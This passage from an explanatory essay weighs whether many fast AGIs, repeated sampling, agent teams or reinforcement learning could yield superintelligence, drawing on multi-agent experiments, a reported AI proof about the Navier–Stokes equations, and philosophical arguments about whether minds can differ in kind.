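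Someone also has to recognise a correct answer. A person who picks one of the thousand answers at random is back to a 0.1% chance of being right. Even a checker that wrongly accepts only 1% of bad answers passes about ten of them for every correct one. Repeated attempts therefore work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker can sort the answers automatically.

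*Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Tmax-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, solved 84.0% of a set of command-line tasks when it had 32 attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, solved 72.8% with one attempt at each. The extra attempts made up for the small model's lower ability, but GLM-5.2 also improved with more attempts and stayed eight points ahead when both models had 32.

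The formula is too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts overall. If every problem is equally hard, ten attempts at each will solve 65% of them. If the model always solves a tenth of the problems and can never solve the others, it will solve only 10% however many attempts it makes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that real mixtures of easy and hard problems can make the failure rate fall as a power of the number of attempts. For example, each halving of the failure rate might take four times as many attempts as the one before.

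Those problems are hard to identify in advance. A model that fails a problem 32 times might have no chance of solving it, or one chance in 10,000 on each attempt. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that testing more problems with the same number of attempts at each is not generally enough to tell what would happen with many more attempts.

Training can also make repeated attempts less useful. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes how training a model to reason often raises its chance of success on the first attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. The training examples usually contain only one or a few solutions to each problem, which teaches the model to rely on a narrower range of methods. A thousand attempts using the same method help much less than the formula implies.

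Breaking a problem into steps can help much more than making extra attempts. Suppose a discovery needs two insights, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in an attempt. Getting both at once takes about a million attempts on average. Someone who can recognise the first insight can look for the two in turn, which takes only about 2,000 attempts. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) uses this approach for scientific hypotheses, first finding the earlier ideas that a hypothesis builds on and then working out how to combine them. Brute-force sampling has to do both at once, and its results level off. The advantage of working in steps depends on being able to judge a half-finished idea, which is often the hard part of research.

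### Longer reasoning

The same computing power could instead let one system think for longer, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of speed. The evidence on which approach is better is mixed. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that repeatedly revising a solution beat writing many separate ones at every budget tested. The gains from revision eventually levelled off, however, and combining it with parallel attempts improved results further. Separate attempts also finished sooner because they could run at the same time.

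Longer sessions helped much less in a study of 12 long technical tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve their work. On one machine-learning task, extending a single agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Having two agents work together for six hours used the same computing time and raised the score by 5.4 points. The single agent had probably settled on an approach early and kept refining it.

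*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites similarly mixed results in earlier work. Long chains of reasoning can beat many short ones on some specially constructed problems, but the best way to divide computing power depends on how hard the problem is, and reasoning for longer sometimes makes answers worse. Genewein and colleagues conclude that current models level off too soon for extra thinking time alone to turn an AGI into an ASI. A system that could keep learning from its own work might not have this limit.

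### Teams that help and teams that don't

Wang and colleagues also compared running 100 agents at once separately, as one large team, and as several small teams. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes, and an automatic scorer picked the best result.

Adding more agents that worked separately soon brought little benefit, and 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Making a single team larger did not reliably raise its score either. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

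They explain this with a simple formula. If *B* agents form teams of size *k*, the expected best score is roughly

*V* ≈ *μₖ* + *σₖ* √(2 ln(*B*/*k*))

Here *μₖ* is the average score of a team of that size and *σₖ* is how much such teams' scores vary. The second term is the benefit of having several results to choose from. One big team gets no such benefit, because ln 1 = 0. Separate agents get the most, but their average score is low. Small teams keep much of this benefit and much of the big team's higher average. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which was not true for several of the tasks. It still correctly predicted whether small teams would beat separate agents on nine of the 12 tasks.

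The formula also shows that the benefit of choice grows slowly with the number of agents. Going from 100 separate agents to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.4. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a similar pattern to the performance of AI research agents, with the gains from extra agents and extra time both growing logarithmically. Its formula assumes that the score approaches perfect as the number of agents grows, so the fit is not evidence that enough agents could do any task.

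Working in teams helped the agents beyond giving them extra attempts. On the machine-learning task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The difference must come from what the agents shared. On the task of formalising a difficult mathematical proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8. This is good evidence of real collective ability, at least where automatic scoring gives the agents feedback on their progress.

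Teams are much less useful on other kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with equal computing budgets. The best result was on financial analysis, where agents could divide up the questions and a team did 80.8% better than a single agent. The worst was on a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, where every team design did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though that threshold has probably moved since the 2025 models tested.

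Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when a manager agent assigned the work, while Kim and colleagues found that central coordination stopped many errors from spreading. A likely explanation for the difference is that the automatic scorer in Wang's study already caught mistakes, so a manager added little except delay.

The best team size also varies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used their computing budget most efficiently with about eight agents. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

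Some of these failures might occur because the agents had only ever worked alone before being put in a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run a small organisation in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. The average gain across 16 tests was 3.6 points, with no benefit on programming. Two models without this training mostly did worse as organisations than alone.

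Zarov and colleagues also let a single agent produce as much total output as the whole organisation. The agent recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's gain but took about three times as long. For this model, most of the benefit came from extra computing, and the organisation's main advantage was that it finished sooner.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest published example of AI teamwork is the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI released in September 2026. It shows that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts smoothly and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the full 88 hours, the total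 would be about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many agents to the problem partway through.

An agent-year also differs from a year of human work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while working on the problem. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, this is about 40 tokens a second for each agent. That is roughly ten times as fast as a person speaks, so the effort combined numbers with speed.

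Having many groups let OpenAI pursue many possibilities at once. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, and OpenAI encouraged them to explore different methods. The groups worked in isolation for only part of the time. OpenAI's staff used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with others, including the group that succeeded. This resembles the arrangement that worked best for Wang and colleagues, which also used many separate teams, but OpenAI's effort was much larger and had people helping to guide the work.

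The number of agents was probably not the main reason for the success, however. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the same effort, fewer than 100 agents running on this model solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or at most about seven agent-months. OpenAI then gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through. It reports no attempt with a single agent, or with 10,000 copies of an older model, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

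Human mathematicians had also made the problem easier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had stacked infinitely many smooth layers of flow to build solutions that break down. Their outside force was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize problem, an obstacle the agents overcame. The two mathematicians had therefore raised *p* in the formula for repeated attempts before the first agent started. Credit is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of his progress with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI says it had heard only rumours and saw none of their work before its release.

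Mathematics suits this approach unusually well. The agents did not have to wait for laboratory results, and a computer could check the finished proof. That check took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reports an estimated computing cost of several million dollars. A similar effort to find a drug that prevents dementia could generate ideas just as quickly, but it would have no equivalent of a proof checker to identify the right one.

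### Would a million AGIs be a superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues argue that numbers and speed could be enough to get from AGI to ASI. They find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not together be a superintelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly think the popular picture of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong.

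The amount of labour would certainly be large enough. A million systems working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI uses tens of thousands of experts as the comparison, and their work amounts to only hundreds of thousands of person-years.

But the human side consists of experts, while Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as about as capable as the median person. A million people with no mathematical training could spend years on the Navier–Stokes problem without making progress. The AGIs would have to learn the subject first. This would take much less effort than teaching a million people, because one system could learn it and engineers could then copy that system a million times. But this works only if a median-level system can become an expert, which not every person can do in every field. It would probably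 be easier for real AGIs, because current models are already far above the median person in many subjects.

Coordination is a harder problem. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of a million has about 500 billion. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that communication made the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose at first and then fell. Large human organisations use departments and managers so that everyone doesn't have to communicate with everyone else, but they lose information at each level.

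Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations could have fewer levels, because an AGI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Giving a million employees one minute each would take a person almost two years without a break, but an executive running 1,000 times faster would need only about 17 hours. This helps less if the employees are equally fast, because the last one in the queue would wait almost two subjective years for an answer. Speeding up everyone makes the organisation faster compared with the outside world, but its internal bottlenecks stay the same. Copies of the executive could share the meetings, but they would have to keep one another informed.

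Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A million copies of Stockfish would all misjudge the same fortress. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this by estimating how many independent agents a group is really worth:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. If *ρ* is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a million are worth 5. As long as *ρ* stays the same, no number of agents can be worth more than 1/*ρ* independent ones.

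In one experiment, 30 agents that debated difficult multiple-choice questions gave no more variety of answers than a single agent. On arithmetic problems, 30 agents that reconsidered their own answers gave about as much variety as six independent agents would, while 30 that saw one another's answers conformed and gave less than two would. Mixing different models increased the variety, but changing how the agents communicated did not. Most of these models were small, and agreement does no harm when the shared answer is right. Still, the results are evidence against treating a million copies as a million independent opinions. A developer could reduce the problem by training systems differently from one another, but they would be harder to coordinate than identical copies.

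Some work also has to happen in order. If each step depends on the result of the last one, extra agents have nothing to do, as in the planning task where every team did worse. Greater speed still helps. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts one after another, but that a group cannot always do what a fast mind can. Genewein and colleagues' claim therefore depends on the systems being fast as well as numerous.

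The history of science may offer some evidence of what happens when the number of researchers grows enormously. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by roughly as much. On these figures, the extra scientists barely increased the overall rate of advances. The reader blames poor organisation, including the fact that scientists can read only a small part of what others publish. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The explanation matters for AGIs because they could read much more than people can, which would ease the first problem, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remain.

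A million fast AGIs would very likely outperform any human organisation at work that they could divide up and check, including much of software, mathematics and engineering design. That would be an enormous change, whether or not it counted as ASI. It is less clear that they would outperform human organisations on "virtually all tasks", as Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI requires, and they leave open which kinds of problem large groups of AGIs could solve. The most doubtful cases are problems that need an idea no human-level mind could have. People have often got past their individual limits by building on one another's notes, so a group can sometimes solve a problem that none of its members could have solved alone. But if some ideas are as far beyond human-level minds as human insight is beyond a dog's, however fast the dog thinks, adding more copies would not help.

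## Whether reasoning can differ in kind

Vinge doubted that speed and numbers could do much more than multiply what a mind can already do. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living", and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He used the term *strong superhumanity* for a mind that is more than a faster human mind, and admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

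Most people will agree that the dog would fail, but there are two ways to explain why. The dog may be unable to form the ideas, or it may be unable to keep them because it has no language or notes, so whatever it worked out in the first century would be lost by the third. People have both, so if that is all the dog lacks, the comparison gives no reason to expect a similar limit on human reasoning. The thought experiment makes it plausible that some minds have limits that extra time cannot remove, but it doesn't show whether human minds do.

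### Abilities that nobody has

Bostrom calls this kind of advantage *quality superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter, such a mind could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at tasks that people can do. Bostrom compares this advantage to the gap between people and other animals, and to the gap between people with and without a particular mental ability.

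The second comparison is more useful because the two people are alike in most other ways. Someone with face blindness may have good eyesight and normal intelligence but still fail to recognise a friend in the street. Careful reasoning about hair, voice and gait helps, but it is slow and unreliable. Similarly, anyone with normal sight can see at a glance that a cup is behind a jug, but working this out from a printed list of brightness values might take days. People have dedicated machinery for seeing but not for subjects such as biochemistry, where they rely on slow general reasoning. A mind with dedicated machinery for biochemistry might understand a protein as easily as people recognise a face.

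Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, which is what it can do as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it can do by first building something better. A fast mind, a large collective and a mind of higher quality would be good at different tasks. But he argues that each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

By that standard, if people can build a quality superintelligence, everything it does is within human indirect reach. This is true but not very informative, since a physicist's parents don't understand physics just because they produced a physicist. Indirect reach is also limited to minds that can start the building process, which excludes a dog, for example, because it could never build a person.

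### Three meanings of "different in kind"

People who argue about differences in kind are often arguing about different claims. There are at least three:

- **Reach.** No practical amount of time or number of copies would let the weaker mind match the stronger one's results.
- **Comprehension.** The weaker mind could not understand the results even with a patient teacher.
- **Invention.** The stronger mind forms concepts that the weaker one could never have formed by itself.

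A dog and a person differ in all three ways, which is probably why the example is so persuasive. Other pairs do not:

| Weaker and stronger | Gap in reach | Gap in comprehension | Gap in invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog and a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most people and Newton, on calculus | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person with pencil and paper and a weather computer | Yes | No | No |
| Grandmasters and AlphaZero | Yes | Partial at most | Unclear |

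Millions of teenagers learn calculus, though very few of them would have invented it, even in a thousand years. A weather computer does only arithmetic that a schoolchild could follow, but no crowd of schoolchildren could finish tomorrow's forecast in time. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions seem to have learned some ideas from them, and nobody knows whether they would eventually have found those ideas without it.

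A gap in reach is therefore easy to produce and needs nothing mysterious. The disagreement is mostly about comprehension and invention.

### The universality objection

The best-known argument against any deep difference comes from the theory of computation. It has four premises:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can act as a universal computer.
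3. Everything a superintelligent machine thinks is a computation.
4. Anyone who can carry out a computation can understand what it produces.

If all four are true, no machine can have a thought that is beyond people in principle. It can only have the thought sooner.

The first premise is a standard result that goes back to Alan Turing. The second is also reasonable, since Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums on paper. People do differ from dogs in this respect, because a dog cannot follow written instructions. The third is hard to deny for an AI, which is a program. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate, but that would be a reason to expect less from machines.

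However, "enough time and memory" can be far more than any person has. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of them. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 110,000 years per token. So the first two premises are compatible with an enormous gap in what different reasoners can do in practice.

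The fourth premise is the weak one. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. His answers are perfect, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything either. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, book and paper. Either way, the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and that is what matters for the universality objection. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning by hand could likewise get every step right without understanding what it was about.

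The physicist David Deutsch has a version of the argument that does not need the fourth premise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He thinks this ability arrives all at once, much as a numeral system can represent every whole number once it has the right rules. In his view, minds with this ability differ only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both.

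The growth of science over the last few centuries supports this position, but it is still a conjecture about explanation, and Turing's result about executing instructions does not prove it. The comparison with numerals can also be used against it. A notation that can write every whole number may have no way to write one half, and someone who had only ever used it for counting would not notice the omission.

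Differences between people are also awkward for Deutsch's view. Some adults never master long division despite years of teaching. If the ability to explain is all or nothing, either these adults could learn quantum field theory given enough time and interest, or a sharp line separates people who have the ability from people who don't. Deutsch could accept the first answer, but a human lifetime is too short to test it.

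### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that thing. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot. Something can be real even if a mind is closed to it. McGinn thought people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In the terms above, he proposed a gap in both comprehension and invention.

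The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals are a poor model for the limits of human understanding. A monkey that cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons cannot understand the question either, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This is a fair objection to McGinn's example but a weaker one to closure in general, because people would not know about the questions they were unable to ask.

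The bigger problem with closure is that a mind can't tell a problem it can never solve from one it hasn't solved yet. A superintelligence might provide the first real test. If it repeatedly made correct predictions using a theory that the ablest students still couldn't learn after decades of good teaching, that would be strong evidence for McGinn's view. Without something like that, closure is hard to confirm or rule out.

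### Is only the equipment "super"?

Some have recently argued that the word "superintelligence" is a mistake. They note that people usually expect a superintelligence because machines can have faster components, larger memory, perfect copying and instant sharing. In their view, these are all just better equipment for doing what minds already do. In one version of the argument, there are exactly eight basic ways to resolve conflicting information, and better hardware cannot add to them.

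This is largely right as a criticism of loose talk. The six advantages of digital systems that Genewein and colleagues list are advantages of equipment. But the case for quality superintelligence rests on different ways of organising thought, such as dedicated machinery for biochemistry, and better hardware is only one way to get those. Difficulty imagining a ninth way is also not enough to show that there is none, because a closed mind would have the same difficulty.

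Some defenders add that if a system cannot explain its output to a person even in principle, the output is not superior reasoning and may be noise. Chess endgames are a counterexample. Programmers have built complete tables for endgames with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In some positions the winning line is more than 500 moves long (ignoring the fifty-move rule). Grandmasters can't say what most of these moves are for, but the moves are not noise, because they win every time.

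But the table doesn't understand the moves either, and there may be no explanation of them shorter than the list of positions. A gap in comprehension requires a stronger mind that understands something the weaker one doesn't, and unexplained success alone doesn't show that such a mind exists.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Two minds can perform the same operations and still end up with a gap in reach that no practical number of copies could close. Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning is right with probability *q*, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *qⁿ*:

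| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The best of these reasoners is only slightly better than the worst on a single step, but it solves a thousand-step problem more than a third of the time. A trillion copies of the worst, each making a trillion attempts a second, would take about 180 trillion years on average to solve it once.

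The gap largely disappears if the weaker reasoner can recognise a mistake as soon as it happens. It can then repeat each step until it gets it right, and a thousand steps take only about 1,100 tries. In practice, the gap therefore depends on how soon errors show up. Retrying can make up for a lot of carelessness in programming, where tests fail within seconds, but not in pension reform, where a government finds out after 20 years whether its changes worked.

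Human evolution may be another example. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Someone who compared only the brains would probably not have predicted libraries or space travel. Language let people keep and correct one another's ideas, and after that the gap between what humans and chimpanzees could do kept growing.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

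Researchers can study these questions on a small scale by comparing a language model before and after training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new ways of reasoning or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

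*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. As in the work on repeated attempts, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

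Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain its correct answers. The trained model's solutions also looked like ones the base model was already likely to write. The researchers concluded that training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds.

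By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a much better one solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. The small model could apparently learn methods that its own trial and error had not found, much as most people can learn Newton's methods but would not have discovered them on their own.

Yue and colleagues recognise that "already had" needs a practical limit. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a literal sense no training could add anything. The claim is meaningful only if "already had" means that the base model finds the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

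By that standard, the best counterexample comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based new puzzles on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen it. A small model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help because it had no successes to reinforce.

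Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family. The model had some help, since people designed the partial credit, but human students also learn with the help of hints.

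*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the original finding. Training usually gives a model about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts anyway, so further practice on it cannot extend the range of problems the model can solve. That practice can still narrow the model's methods, which makes other problems harder. In the paper's experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised single-attempt success on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

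After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost more problems than it gained. Chen and colleagues then designed a method that concentrates on problems the model hasn't solved yet. On a 2025 mathematics contest, it raised the share solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the method roughly tied with the base model. This is decent evidence that ordinary training hides some gains, though the evidence that they are large is weak.

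Or the two sides may be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the arithmetic of long chains to reinforcement learning and calls the obstacle a "multiplicative barrier". Training makes each existing skill more reliable, so the model can solve new problems whose long solutions it previously had almost no chance of completing.

Models can also combine old skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player uses given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and arrange the calculation in patterns they had not seen. They remained unreliable on some of the more lopsided patterns.

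The results are much worse when a problem calls for a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a different approach. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness. For example, a model trained on simulations of balls bouncing in rotating boxes had trouble with starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

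*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, describes an emerging view that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. A narrower study from November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), fits the first part of this view, finding that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

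Most of this work used small models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies now use, so it would be rash to conclude that the method can't produce new strategies. AlphaZero began with random moves, so it had almost no chess skill for training to bring out. If each round of training slightly extends what a model can do, enough rounds could take it far beyond where it started. However, the rules of chess provided a perfectly reliable way to score AlphaZero's games throughout training, and most subjects have no equivalent.

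### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a related doubt that applies to AI in general. Today's models learn mainly from text that people wrote using concepts they already had. The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that such systems may be unable to get beyond those concepts. If so, a model could be superhuman in speed and memory without having any ideas of a new kind.

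They illustrate this with an imaginary model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

It probably couldn't, but neither could anyone alive in 1600. Getting from there to general relativity took about three centuries, new instruments and many experiments. The example therefore doesn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of evidence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test, which Genewein and colleagues quote: give an AI the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 Hassabis said the answer was clearly no. The test would be hard to run well, because there is much less text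 from before 1915, and a model trained only on that might fail because it had too little to learn from.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, bases the barrier on a stronger claim, that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts because an agent with experiences must connect symbols to physical reality. AlphaZero challenges that claim because it arrived at many familiar chess concepts, and apparently some unfamiliar ones, without seeing a human game. Lerchner could reply that the rules of chess are already symbols, so AlphaZero never had to decide which features of a messy world were worth naming.

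The philosopher Margaret Boden's three types of creativity help clarify the disagreement. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, such as a surprising move in Go. *Transformative* creativity changes the rules or concepts, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, mostly in the first two types, and suggest that the third may be what distinguishes ASI. The experiments with reinforcement learning fit this view, since models did worst when they needed a new strategy.

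AI might also form different concepts from people's because it is less limited in how fast it can communicate. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, points out that people think much faster than they can communicate, which forces them to compress what they know into general ideas. A machine that can send its raw data to another machine has less need to compress it, and might therefore end up with fewer abstractions than people, or with ones that people find strange.

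ASI might be possible even if the barrier is real. Genewein and colleagues again suggest large groups of systems as a route to it. A system could also learn from sensors and experiments instead of text, though it would have to wait for the results.

### Proofs that people can check

AI's mathematical results from 2026 are the most impressive evidence of what its reasoning can do. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. Many of these results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

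Checking a result is much easier than discovering it, so people can be sure of a result they couldn't have found. The checker matters because mathematical writing can sound confident and still be wrong.

None of this yet shows a difference in kind. The Navier–Stokes proof extended a strategy that human mathematicians had already developed, and others were working on the problem with AI help, so it would be hard to argue that people could never have found a proof. Mathematicians can also follow how the proof works. The AI's reaching the result first is remarkable, but it isn't evidence that the AI can understand or invent things people can't.

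A checked proof raises the same problem as Searle's Chinese room, because every step can be correct without anyone understanding the idea behind the proof. Many mathematicians care most about that idea.

The view is older than the AI proofs. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. Collas describes the part of mathematics that machines now produce as the "residue" of the work. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise says the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. He co-authored the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the problems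 that AI creates for research. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

This is mainly an argument about what mathematics is for, and it would hold even if AI reasoned exactly as people do. A proof that nobody understands may contain no illuminating idea. The first proof of the four-colour theorem, in 1976, used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians found it unsatisfying for that reason. Alternatively, a proof may contain an idea that nobody has had time to extract. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other experts took about three years to work through it fully.

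Only a proof built on an idea that people *cannot* learn would show a gap in comprehension, and no known AI proof appears to be built on one. Researchers could look for such a proof by adapting the AlphaZero study. An AI would teach mathematicians the idea behind a proof, and researchers would then test them on new problems that the idea should help to solve, alongside a comparison group that had studied other proofs. If the first group did better, that would show that people can learn the idea. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the AI might have taught the idea badly.

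## Whether superintelligence requires AGI first

The claim that superintelligence requires AGI can mean two things. It can mean that anything that counts as a superintelligence also counts as an AGI, which is true on most definitions but not very interesting. It can also mean that someone has to build a roughly human-level system before anyone can build a superhuman one. This second claim is more interesting, and it may be false.

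### What follows from the definitions

A superintelligence far exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. AGI only requires matching people in most domains, so every superintelligence is at least an AGI. This treats AGI as a minimum standard, as Gubrud and Goertzel did. If "AGI" instead means human level and no higher, a superintelligence is not an AGI.

By definition, any ASI would also meet the standard for AGI, but this doesn't settle whether engineers will build a less capable AGI first. A two-metre man and a two-metre statue are both at least 1.8 metres tall, but only the man was ever exactly 1.8 metres tall, because he grew.

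Even the claim about definitions can fail if the two definitions measure different things. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by competence, whereas people call a child intelligent because of how well it learns. Competence and learning ability go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them, since a released model can be fixed software that performs tasks without learning. If such a model beat everyone at every existing task, it might be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and still fail Chollet's test for AGI, because it couldn't learn a skill that people invented next year. The natural reply is that learning is itself one of the domains in Bostrom's definition, so a model that can't learn doesn't beat people at virtually everything.

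### When the last weakness closes

The historical claim looks doubtful as soon as one considers a jagged profile. Take again the invented system that performs at three times the median adult's level in eight domains and at half that level in the other two. Suppose that every ability doubles each year and that five times the median is enough to surpass the best people. (Real abilities don't come in such convenient units.) The system then passes these milestones:

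| Milestone | Rule | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Eight of ten domains at the median or above | −1.6 |
| ASI | Eight of ten domains at five times the median | 0.7 |
| AGI | All ten domains at the median or above | 1.0 |
| ASI | All ten domains at five times the median | 3.3 |

Under the second and third rules, the system becomes a superintelligence about three months before it becomes an AGI. This is possible only because the ASI rule allows two weak domains, while the AGI rule allows none. If the same rule is used for both, AGI comes first by 2.3 years. With the lenient rule for AGI and the strict one for ASI, the gap is almost five years. People who disagree about whether there will be a long human-level stage may therefore just be using different rules.

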